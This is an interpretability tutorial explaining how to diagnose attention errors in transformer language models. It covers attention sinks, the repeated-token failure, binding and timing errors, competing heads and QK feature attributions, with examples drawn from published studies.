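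Deleting the sink by setting the neurons to zero everywhere reduced the model's accuracy in classifying images by about 20%. Shifting the neurons' activity to an extra blank token moved the sink out of the image and left the accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. The model therefore needed a sink, but the sink could be outside the image. Moving it there also improved results on tasks that depend on local detail, including a 20-point gain on one measure of locating objects without labels.

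Unlike sinks in text, sinks in images can hold useful information, so a diagnostician shouldn't assume they are empty. A simple classifier given only the vector of a sink patch identified the main object in 84.5% of images, compared with 73.3% when given the vector of a patch from the centre of the image.

The method of finding sinks can also mislead. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest vectors in each model, so every model has outliers by this definition, even one whose largest vectors are only slightly above average.

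### Testing whether a sink does harm

The first step is to measure how much each token contributes to the head's output by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its value vector after the head's output matrix, $W_O$, has transformed it. If the sink's contribution is small compared with the rest, its value is unlikely to have caused the error. A short vector can still matter if it points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one, so the result should be confirmed with an ablation that sets only the sink's value to zero and keeps all the attention weights. If the logit difference stays the same, the sink's value did not cause the error.

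Removing the sink from the softmax tests something different, because the other tokens then share all the weight. In the five-token example, with no matching token, the other four have a combined weight of only 0.026. Without the sink, their combined weight is 1, so they contribute about 38 times as much to the head's output. If the answer gets worse, this shows only that the sink was needed to keep the other tokens' weights low, not that it contained useful information.

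An improvement after removing the sink can also mislead, because the sink may not have caused the error. Suppose the last token has a score of 8 in a correct run and 4 in a faulty one, while the sink has a score of 5 in both. The last token's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.27, and most of the attention goes to the sink. Removing the sink raises the weight back to 0.95 and may correct the answer, but it doesn't explain why the last token's score fell. Before concluding that the sink is the cause, it helps to compare its score in the two runs of a matched pair. If the score rose, or if a new sink appeared, the sink itself needs explaining.

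Weakening the sink gradually also helps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing sinks completely made models consistently worse, while moderate weakening improved them. A sink can therefore be too strong and still be necessary. But this result describes average performance, so it can't show whether a sink caused a particular wrong answer.

### A case where sinks were not the cause

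Sinks are so conspicuous that they make tempting explanations for unrelated problems. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested this suspicion and rejected it. They replaced each head's attention with an average over many texts, and used the averages to predict how the typical vector of each word changes from layer to layer. The predictions worked reasonably well for most models but failed for Llama-3.2-3B, where a single MLP layer near the start multiplied the error by 17. (These were errors in the researchers' predictions, not mistakes by the model.)

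Of the 50 tokens with the greatest amplification, 43 were newlines, punctuation or other markers of boundaries. Such tokens often act as sinks, and sinks begin to form in the same layer. Adler and colleagues tested three explanations based on this:

- Boundary tokens might be local sinks. They did receive 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as ordinary words, but mostly not from the queries that attend to the opening marker. How much attention a token attracted also didn't predict how much its error grew.
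- Boundary tokens might carry massive activations. Their median in the relevant coordinates was 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ordinary words.
- Each boundary token might have massive activations in some contexts but not others, which would make its average vector unrepresentative. The values did not form two such groups.

Holding the outlier coordinates at their usual values didn't help either. When the researchers excluded 67 newline, whitespace and punctuation tokens and repeated the analysis, the predictions still failed, and the largest errors moved to words such as "but" and "is". About 25 of the MLP layer's 8,192 internal gates accounted for 95% of the excess error, while 25 randomly chosen gates accounted for 0.1%. The sinks appeared at the same tokens and in the same layer as the problem but didn't cause it.

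### Why models fail to repeat a word many times

A sink does seem to be part of the cause when a language model fails to keep repeating a word. If a user asks it to repeat one word over and over, it may do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. Researchers reported in 2023 that ChatGPT sometimes produced passages from its training data this way, which makes the failure a security problem. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) examines the mechanism, mainly in Llama 2.

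Attention maps showed that, in the middle layers, the repeated words received about as much attention as the first token does in an ordinary sentence. With more repetitions, the repeated word's vector in the residual stream also grew longer, until it was about as long as the vector at the opening marker. Ordinary words had much shorter vectors. This suggested that the model was turning the repeated words into sinks.

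To find the neurons responsible, the researchers ranked those in an early MLP layer by how much each added to the first token's vector, then set the top-ranked ones to zero. Zeroing one or two was enough to reduce the abnormal vector lengths at both the first token and the repeated words. They found such neurons in Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral.

In Llama 2, neurons that normally respond to the first token also responded to later ones because the first attention layer detects tokens that have received only their own information. The model has no direct signal for absolute position, but many heads in this layer tend to attend to any token except the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so the heads must attend to the first token itself. This makes their output different enough for a single MLP neuron to distinguish the first token from all the others.

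A long repetition produces almost the same output. Each copy of the word has the same value in the first layer, because rotary position embeddings change only queries and keys. A head therefore reads the same vector from the copies no matter how it divides its weight among them. Only the text before the repetition can change the output, and its share of the attention shrinks as the copies accumulate, through the same dilution effect. If all scores are equal, ten earlier tokens have 10% of the weight when there are 90 copies and 1% when there are 990.

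Yona and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose the text before the repetition has $k$ tokens and the word then appears $n$ times. In one attention layer, the output at the last copy differs from the output for the word alone by at most

$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest value and $\delta$ is the largest possible difference between two scores. This bound approaches zero as $n$ grows. The researchers extended the result to any fixed number of layers. In plain words, the last word of a sufficiently long repetition becomes indistinguishable from the same word standing alone at the start of a text. The theorem doesn't say how many repetitions a real model needs, but the researchers measured the first layer's output in Llama 2 and found that it came close well within the length of text the model can process.

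Two other papers support parts of this explanation. When Gu and colleagues filled entire texts with one repeated token, the sink on the first token disappeared in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, because every copy had massive activations and the attention spread over all of them. In GPT2-XL, the share of heads with a sink fell only from 77% to 62%. That model adds a separate position vector to each token before the first layer, so copies of the same token don't have identical vectors. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested more directly the role of a token attending only to itself, by forcing the sixteenth token to put all its weight on itself. In Llama 2, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.5 on the first token fell from 88% to 54%, as one would expect if the sixteenth token had become another sink.

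### A prediction and a patch

If the fault lies in how the first layer detects the start of a text, any input whose tokens look similar enough to the relevant heads should produce the same false sinks, even without exact repetition. Yona and colleagues identified such inputs by studying which heads handled which tokens, and found that these inputs produced abnormally long vectors without repeating any word. An explanation based on repetition itself would not have predicted this. Filtering out repeated words would also leave the fault in place.

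The researchers designed a patch that changes the neuron's activation instead. It leaves the activation at the first token unchanged, so the model keeps its normal sink. At every later position in the prompt, it sets the activation to the value recorded at the second token, which normally isn't a sink. It also stops new sinks from forming while the model generates text. The patch prevented the failure in the examples they show, though they don't report how often it works. The table shows how it changed scores on five standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

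| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible. That seems fair for Llama 2, but Mistral's score fell on all five benchmarks, so the patch may slightly impair that model.

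### Which links the researchers tested

Some steps in this diagnosis rest on interventions and others only on observation.

| Link in the explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The first layer treats a long repetition like a first token | Observed in Llama 2, and proved for the limit of endless repetition |
| A few neurons then make the repeated words' vectors abnormally long | Intervention: setting the neurons to zero shortened the vectors in four models |
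| The long vectors attract attention | Observed together, with support from other work on sinks |
| The neurons' activity makes the model stop repeating | Intervention: the patch prevented this in examples, without a measured success rate |
| Other inputs can trigger the same fault | Tested by changing the input, also without a success rate |
| The false sinks cause the release of training data | Unexplained |

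The evidence is weakest for the claim that the misplaced attention itself derails the output. The patch changes a neuron, which changes the whole vector at the repeated word, and later MLP layers take that vector as input just as later attention layers do. Showing that attention is responsible would require leaving the neuron active and restoring only the attention weights to normal, and Yona and colleagues report no such experiment.

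The explanation of the first layer may not apply to other models either, since the researchers found its particular behaviour only in Llama 2. Even in Llama 2, some words did not produce sinks however often they were repeated in the experiment. The theorem implies that with enough repetition these words must also resemble a first token, so they may need more repetitions than the researchers tried, or the neurons may not respond to them even at the start of a text.

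## Checking causes in the content: misleading features, late information and competing heads

The checks for length, position and sinks mostly don't change the meaning of the relevant passage. If a failure persists through them, the cause is probably in the information the heads use. An earlier head may send a later one a poor signal about where to read, or the model may have linked a name to the wrong attribute. A head may also read the right token but get the wrong information from it, or read it before the needed information is there. Finally, two sets of heads may promote different answers, and the set promoting the wrong one may have more influence on the output. These faults can all produce the same wrong answer, sometimes with the same attention map, so diagnosis requires pairs of prompts that distinguish between them.

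Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 and other models released between 2019 and 2024. It shows which mechanisms can occur, but the percentages may not hold for current models.

### Crowded signals between heads

In GPT-2 small's name task, the S-Inhibition heads write a signal that steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examined how much information this signal can carry, and whether its limits explain a seemingly arbitrary failure. The paper's "laundry list" prompts list several objects to buy, then repeat all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. GPT-2 small got 64% right with three objects and did worse as the list grew. Accuracy also varied a lot with the order of the objects, because the model tended to answer with the last one whether or not it was correct.

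To find the signal, the researchers took apart the heads' weight matrices. A head in GPT-2 small compresses a vector of 768 numbers to 64 and expands it again, so its OV circuit is a sum of 64 simple parts, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. For each part, they calculated how well its output matches what the Name Mover's QK circuit reads:

$$\text{composition score} = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert \, \lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

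Here $W_1$ is the part of the earlier head, $W_2$ is the later head's QK matrix, and the bars denote the size of a matrix. The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, but single parts stood out clearly. In one S-Inhibition head, the highest-scoring part was five standard deviations above the average. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single head usually lowered the Name Mover's preference for the right name by 7% to 14%.

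Merullo and colleagues then replaced a head's output with a multiple of its best part's direction. A large positive multiple made the Name Mover avoid one of the two names, and a large negative multiple made it avoid the other, depending only on which name came first. This agrees with the earlier finding that the signal mostly encodes the names' order. Copying just this signal between matched prompts in the name task removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average but switched the answer in only 35% of cases.

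In longer lists, varying one direction moved the Name Mover's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers therefore combined three such directions and tried 21 settings of each, or 9,261 combinations. The combinations formed regions, each directing attention to a different object. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

In the final experiment, the researchers set the signal to a point in the region for the right answer. Accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. This shows that the Name Mover often picks the right object when it receives a better signal, so part of the fault lies before it. The remaining errors with eight objects are consistent with a crowded signal, although other faults could also have caused them. The method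 can't be used as a repair, because the researchers had to tell the model where the right answer was.

Larger models of the time, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, also got worse as the list grew, but more slowly. Pythia-6.9B did well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether such models use the same mechanism with more capacity or a different one.

Errors that increase with the number of items, even when filler keeps the total length constant, suggest a crowded signal. If the signal is crowded, the fault should also be on the query side, so patching the path from the earlier heads into the later head's query should restore the attention weight on the correct token.

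### Confused binding

In a list of pairs, the model must also match each item with its partner. For example, a prompt might read "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies, mostly of very short lists, suggested that models use position, locating Tim in the fourth clause and then retrieving the food from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that with longer lists, models combine this with two other mechanisms.

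They separated the three with a second prompt: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They saved the residual stream at the end of this prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and copied it into the run on the first prompt. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer:

- **Position.** The second prompt asks about the second clause, and the second clause of the first prompt contains "jam".
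- **Content** (the researchers call this lexical). The second prompt asks about Ann, who loves "ale" in the first prompt.
- **Pointer** (reflexive). An earlier step has already found "pie" and passes on a pointer that matches only that word, so the answer is "pie".

Without the patch, the answer is "tea".

Models need the pointer because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include the name Tim, so the model can answer a question about Tim by attending to "tea". But the vector at "Tim" can't include "tea", because "tea" comes later, so the model needs the pointer to answer "Who loves tea?" To check that they had copied a pointer and not the answer itself, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loved "cod", a word missing from the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" after the original patch, but it did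 when they patched one layer later.

In lists of 20 clauses, position determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2 2B. Many of the others came from clauses close to the one that the position signal indicated, so the signal had become blurred. The researchers describe the mixture with a formula for the logit of the answer in clause $i$:

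$$Y_i = w_P\, N(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

The three signals point to clauses $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. In an ordinary run, these are all the same clause. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. $N$ is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ is greatest for clauses in the middle.

Suppose $w_P$ is 10. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the position signal gives the right clause a logit 6.9 higher than its neighbour's, which makes it about 1,000 times as likely. If $\sigma$ is 3, the lead is only 0.07, and the right clause is 7% more likely than its neighbour. A content signal that adds 3 to that lead makes it about 22 times as likely. The content and pointer signals therefore provide most of the right clause's lead in the middle of a list, and if they weaken, errors should land on nearby clauses.

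The formula's predictions scored 0.95 for agreement with Gemma's, where 1 means identical. A formula that used only an exact position signal scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for assuming all the answers are equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so the blur isn't limited to small models. The blur resembles the crowding in GPT-2 small, where the ends of a list were also easiest to address, but the two signals may work differently.

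When the researchers placed 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the content signal weakened, and the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. They suggest that this might explain why models lose information in the middle of long texts. Their experiments deliberately make the signals conflict, so they don't show which signal failed in any particular wrong answer. If a wrong answer comes from a neighbouring clause, the most likely cause is a blurred position signal. If it belongs to a similar name elsewhere in the list, such as Anna instead of Ann, the content signal is more likely to have failed.

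### Information that arrives too late

A head can attend to the right token before that token contains the information the head needs. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) studied this with two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The early layers identify John Lennon at the position of "Imagine". Attention then carries this information to the last token, where later layers find Yoko Ono.

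From 82,020 such questions, they selected failures in which the model could answer both steps separately. For example, it could answer who performed "Imagine" and who John Lennon's spouse was, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its failure on the combined question. This left 202 to 595 failures for each of six Llama and Pythia models.

To find the layer where each answer appeared, they inserted residual stream vectors into another prompt that made the model describe what the vectors represented. The table shows the average layer at which each of two events first occurred in Llama 3 8B.

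| Event | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The first step's answer appears | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves to the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |

When the model failed, information moved to the last token before the first step's answer had usually appeared. This fits late information, but the comparison with successes is rough because the researchers used a different test for each. They detected movement mainly by blocking attention to the earlier token. For right answers, they checked whether blocking made the model wrong, while for wrong answers, they counted any change in the text it produced. The first step's answer also appeared later in failures in only four of the six models. In the other two, Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier.

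A more direct test is back-patching. The researchers saved a vector from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model processed it through the intervening layers a second time. This adds no information from outside the run, so if the model had failed only because it ran out of layers, it should now sometimes succeed. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

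These figures are best-case results, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as corrected if any combination of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has up to 496 combinations, and a few might work by luck. A good control would be the same number of patches with vectors from unrelated questions. Patches at the last token did work best when they moved a vector from an upper layer to a lower one, which fits the timing explanation. The researchers don't propose back-patching as a practical repair, because nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. They expect having the model write out its intermediate steps would work much better.

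Late information can also cause a model to misinterpret a single word. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2025) gives the example of John, who is going fishing and walks over to the bank. If the model hasn't properly used the context to interpret "bank", it may answer that he can make an ATM transaction there. A head that attends to "bank" is then reading from the right word, so changing its attention weights wouldn't necessarily help.

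### Copying from the prompt against recalling a fact

Heads can also attend to the same token but have opposite effects on the answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying from the prompt gives "Google", while recalling the fact gives "Apple". GPT-2 small favoured the word from the prompt in 96% of cases.

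The researchers measured how each head's output changed the logits of the two words. The heads that promoted "Google" attended strongly to "Google", but so did the heads that favoured "Apple". Two of the latter, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of all the heads' influence in favour of "Apple". They attend to "Google" and lower its logit, much as the Negative Name Movers do in the name task. When the researchers removed both heads, the share of prompts on which the model recalled the fact fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

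An attention map would be misleading here. Someone who wanted the model to answer "Apple" might reduce attention to "Google" everywhere, including in these two heads, where that would help the wrong answer. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to "Google" by five, and the share of answers that contradicted the real fact fell from 96% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads reduced it from 70% to 50%. These results show that the heads can control the outcome, but not that their attention to "Google" was too low to begin with.

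Whether following the redefinition is a fault depends on the task. A user who asks for a hypothetical redefinition wants "Google", but one who has pasted in an unreliable document probably wants "Apple". The paper calls following the redefinition the correct mechanism when it reports the 96%, but later counts the same answers as factual errors.

The models also recalled the real fact more often when the two candidate words were closer in meaning, and this effect was generally stronger in larger models. Someone comparing two prompts should therefore use pairs of candidate words that are about equally similar.

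Later papers apply the idea of competition to other errors. Rai (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, attributes mistakes in balancing parentheses to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) traces false statements in general to false associations that outweigh faithful ones. It also describes how to find the part of a prompt that triggers the error, by varying the context at random and recording how likely the false statement is each time. This could help a diagnostician choose which words to change in a matched pair.

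### Heads that copy false demonstrations

Copying can also do harm when a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples before asking them to classify a new text. In the version with wrong answers, they swapped the labels consistently, for example by labelling every positive review "negative". With 40 examples, the swapped labels lowered the average accuracy of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, by 28 percentage points.

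To find where the two versions diverged, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the residual stream at each earlier layer. This method, the logit lens, shows which answer the model would give if it stopped there. GPT-J's accuracy was similar with true and false labels until about layer 13, after which it fell with false labels. On all but one of the datasets, stopping at layer 16 gave better results than running the whole model.

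They then removed either the heads or the MLP layers after layer 16. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 datasets.

| Model | False labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without late heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without late MLP layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Late attention caused much of the harm in GPT-J. But in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, removing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with false labels, from 45.2% to 44.4%.

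The researchers suspected that the cause was heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. They used a toy dataset in which a vegetable such as "beet" might follow vegetables labelled "sport", and measured how much more each head attended to the labels of examples in the same class as the new item than to other labels. They then removed the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, and tested the model on the 14 other datasets. This shrank the gap in accuracy between true and false labels by an average of 38.9%, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were true, whereas removing five random heads barely reduced the gap.

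This is good evidence that these heads contribute to the fault, because the researchers chose them on one dataset and tested them on others. They also measured the heads' outputs on the toy dataset, where the five heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five heads. But removing the heads still left more than 60% of the gap, so other components must matter too. When half of the labels were false, removing the heads closed only 15% of the gap on average and slightly widened it on one hate speech dataset.

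In a preliminary analysis, Halawi and colleagues saw a similar divergence between early and late layers when a prompt contained malicious instructions. They mention later work that used this pattern to detect such attacks.

### Wrong content at the right token

Even if a head reads the right token at the right time, an earlier layer may have stored false information in that token's vector. *A Lens into Interpretable Transformer Mistakes via Semantic Dependency* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied how models in the BERT, GPT and LLaMA families represent words whose meaning depends on other words. The study changed the meaning of part of a text and measured how the tokens' vectors shifted. Most tokens mainly kept their own meaning through the layers, and the final layer could represent the links between words correctly. But when the models answered questions wrongly, the mistake often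 came from tokens that encoded a wrong link.

Suppose a model reads "The red box holds a pen and the blue box holds a key" and is asked which box holds the key. If an earlier layer has written "red" at the position of "key", a later head can correctly attend to "key" and still copy the wrong colour, and its attention map would not show the error.

Dong and colleagues also found that such errors are hard to fix by adjusting parameters, because the same parameters can encode a correct link in one context and an incorrect one in another. There may therefore be no defective parameter to find, and changing the parameters involved could cause errors in sentences that the model now handles well. The diagnostician instead has to explain what in the context made the parameters produce the wrong link.

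Training may partly explain this. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports that models tend to learn surface patterns such as syntax and formatting first. The training objective it proposes, based on this finding, improved performance on variable-binding tasks more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. A model that still relies on surface patterns could easily link "key" to the wrong box when both clauses have the same form, although this is conjecture and not a result from the paper.

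### Choosing a matched pair

Each pair below isolates one suspected cause. The result in the last column supports that cause, but patching should confirm it.

| Suspected cause | Matched pair | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded signal between heads | A short list and a long one, with filler to equalise the length | Accuracy is lower with the long list, and patching the later head's query restores the right token's weight |
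| Confused binding | The same list with the relevant clause at the end and in the middle | Errors appear when it is in the middle, and they mostly come from neighbouring clauses |
| Late information | A two-step question after a sentence that states the first step's answer, and after a neutral sentence | The stated answer corrects the error, and so does back-patching without it |
| Copying against recall | The same prompt with a false statement and with a true one | The false statement changes the answer, and heads that attend to the false word have opposite effects on its logit |
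| Copied false demonstrations | The same examples with true labels and with false ones | Early layers favour similar answers, and removing label-copying heads narrows the gap more than removing random heads |
| Wrong content at the right token | The same sentence with one related word changed, so that the model links the words correctly | Patching the head's values restores the answer, while patching its attention weights does not |

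## Explaining why a head scored the wrong token highly

Patching can trace a head's error to its query or to the key of a particular token. But several features usually contribute to each query or key, which is a list of numbers (64 of them in GPT-2 small). Explaining the error requires finding which features gave the wrong token a higher score than the right one.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

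The attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the vector at the query position and in the vector at the key position. If both vectors are sums of parts, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of a query-side part and a key-side part.

To get the parts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of feature directions and describes each residual stream vector with only a few of them:

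$$x_i = \sum_a f_{ia} u_a + b + e_i$$

Here $u_a$ is the direction of feature $a$, $f_{ia}$ is its strength at position $i$, $b$ is a fixed bias, and $e_i$ is the error, the part of the vector that the dictionary fails to capture. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big(\sum_{a,c} f_{ia} f_{jc}\; u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K u_c \;+\; \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e\Big)$$

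Most models also normalise the residual stream before computing queries and keys. Researchers replace that step with a linear approximation so that they can still write the attention score as a sum of contributions.

This invented example uses numbers that match the four-token case from the first section. The prompt is "The doctor is Lee. The hospital porter is Kim. The doctor's name is". The head should attend to "Lee", but it gives "Lee" a score of 4 and "Kim" a score of 5. Two other tokens score 1 each, and we can ignore the rest.

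| Query feature and key feature | Score at "Lee" | Score at "Kim" | Kim's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "about to say a name" and "name" | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| "doctor" and "doctor" | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| "doctor" and "hospital" | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Bias and error terms | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The pair "doctor" and "hospital" explains the error. The match between "about to say a name" and "name" is the largest term in Kim's score, but it doesn't explain the error because Lee's score contains the same term. Removing the "hospital" feature from Kim's key should therefore lower Kim's score from 5 to 2 and raise Lee's weight from 0.26 to 0.81. Removing the "name" feature from both keys should leave Kim ahead.

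Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the quantity to decompose is the wrong token's lead:

$$s_{iw} - s_{ir} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K (x_w - x_r)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $w$ is the wrong token and $r$ the right one. A lead can also come from something missing at the right token. If neither the "hospital" feature at "Kim" nor the "doctor" feature at "Lee" were present, both names would score 2, and Kim's score on its own would look normal.

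*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same point about features in general. A raw score shows how strongly two features interact, but not which key gets the most attention. The paper therefore applies softmax across the whole dictionary, as if each feature were a token. This shows which key features a head would attend to most for a given query feature. But real tokens carry several features at once, and only a few tokens compete in any one text, so this method can suggest which features may be responsible but can't replace a comparison of the two tokens.

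### QK attributions and head loadings

In the 2025 research note *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described why models attend where they do as their biggest remaining question about attention. The group had already built attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on a single prompt. To keep these influences linear, the researchers froze the attention weights at their values on that prompt. A graph could therefore show that information had moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended that way. Each edge also summed the effects of all the heads involved, so it did not show which heads to examine.

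Kamath and colleagues filled both gaps in July 2025. Their QK attributions are the sum of feature pairs above, sorted by size. To choose the heads, they compute a head loading, which is one head's share of an edge between two features:

$$\text{loading}_h = f_s f_t \,\big(u_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h u_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

The loading is large if the source feature $s$ and the target feature $t$ are both strong, the head's OV circuit maps the direction of $s$ to the direction of $t$, and the head gives the source token a large attention weight. A head that attends strongly to the source token but writes something unrelated to $t$ has a small loading.

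This works only if the information passes through one attention layer at a time. With three layers of 20 heads between two features, information can go through one head or none in each layer, which gives 21³, or 9,261, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoided having to trace so many routes by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. However, the influences that pass through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

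The researchers tested the method on the "Aunt Sally" prompt from the first section. The heads that copied "Sally" responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key at "Sally", but only within the QK circuits of the selected heads, so the heads could still copy the same information. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. This required changing 3% to 10% of all heads. When the researchers froze the other heads' attention, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because self-repair could no longer hide the effect.

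### Choosing the right option

The multiple-choice case is the most useful for diagnosis because it shows how the model normally attends to the right option. The prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier graph showed a direct edge from the token "B" to the answer "B", which doesn't explain why the model chose that option.

Head loadings identified a fairly small group of heads. Their scores came mainly from the interaction between a query feature that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key feature for "correct answer". The query-side bias also interacted with the "correct answer" feature, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when the query feature is active.

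To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, first alone and then while adding it to option A or C. They report that the changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism. They could not fully explain where the feature came from. It seemed to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

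This mechanism failed in the preliminary study from the first section, where a statement of harmful intent made the model pick wrong options. The cause was a negative interaction between refusal and harm features, which an explanation listing only the positive terms would have missed.

### Is the banana yellow?

In another case, the model answered "Yes" when it had to say whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when the prompt said red instead. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first identified the banana's colour and then compared it with the stated one, as they had expected. In both versions, features at "banana" fed into the judgement at the colour word, and the differences between those features didn't explain the different answers.

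Different heads carried the information for each color. The concordance heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and wrote a signal that the property was plausible. The discordance heads attended from "red" to "banana" and wrote a signal that the statement was discordant. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse.

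The researchers then weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in these heads' queries on the "yellow" prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head from either group also reversed the answer. The same heads seemed to check sums. With "18+5=23", a query feature for numbers five apart interacted with the "5", and changing the "5" to "6" reversed the signs of the interactions.

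This is good evidence that the feature pairs controlled both the attention and the answer. It also shows why the choice of head matters. If the model wrongly accepts a red banana, the cause may be that a discordance head failed to attend to "banana", and someone who examined only the heads that attended to "banana" would miss it.

### What QK attributions leave out

Because QK attributions explain each position's score separately, the diagnostician still has to compare positions by hand, as in the Lee and Kim example.

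Error terms also limit how much the feature pairs can explain. If the error terms in the example had contributed −1.5 at "Lee" and +1 at "Kim", they would have added 2.5 to Kim's lead, almost as much as the "hospital" feature. The feature pairs would still be correct, but they would explain only part of that lead.

Position can also raise a score without appearing in any feature. Kamath and colleagues left its role in the "Aunt Sally" case for future work. You can check for this effect with the earlier test, which recomputes scores with different position numbers.

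A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. Jermyn and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could use a weighted combination of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features became harder to interpret. Part of the reason for attending to a token may therefore lie in other heads.

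### From "Ivory" to an unrelated "a"

Explaining one puzzling attention weight can take a lot of work, as in the HeadVis case from the first section, where a head attended from "Ivory" to the word "a". HeadVis is a tool for studying a head's behaviour across many texts. Luger and colleagues noticed that this head attended mostly between places and people. They ruled out the obvious explanation, that it links related ones, because it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is better known for playing for the Nets.

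Researchers tested the head on their own sentences, each with one item that didn't belong. In one, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. They then generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", with four cities from the country and one from abroad. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head had ignored where the cities were, this would have happened about 20% of the time.

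In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices were applied, the similarity was −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign ones. The head therefore lowers the scores of the country's own cities rather than raising those of foreign cities, and softmax shifts attention to the remaining tokens.

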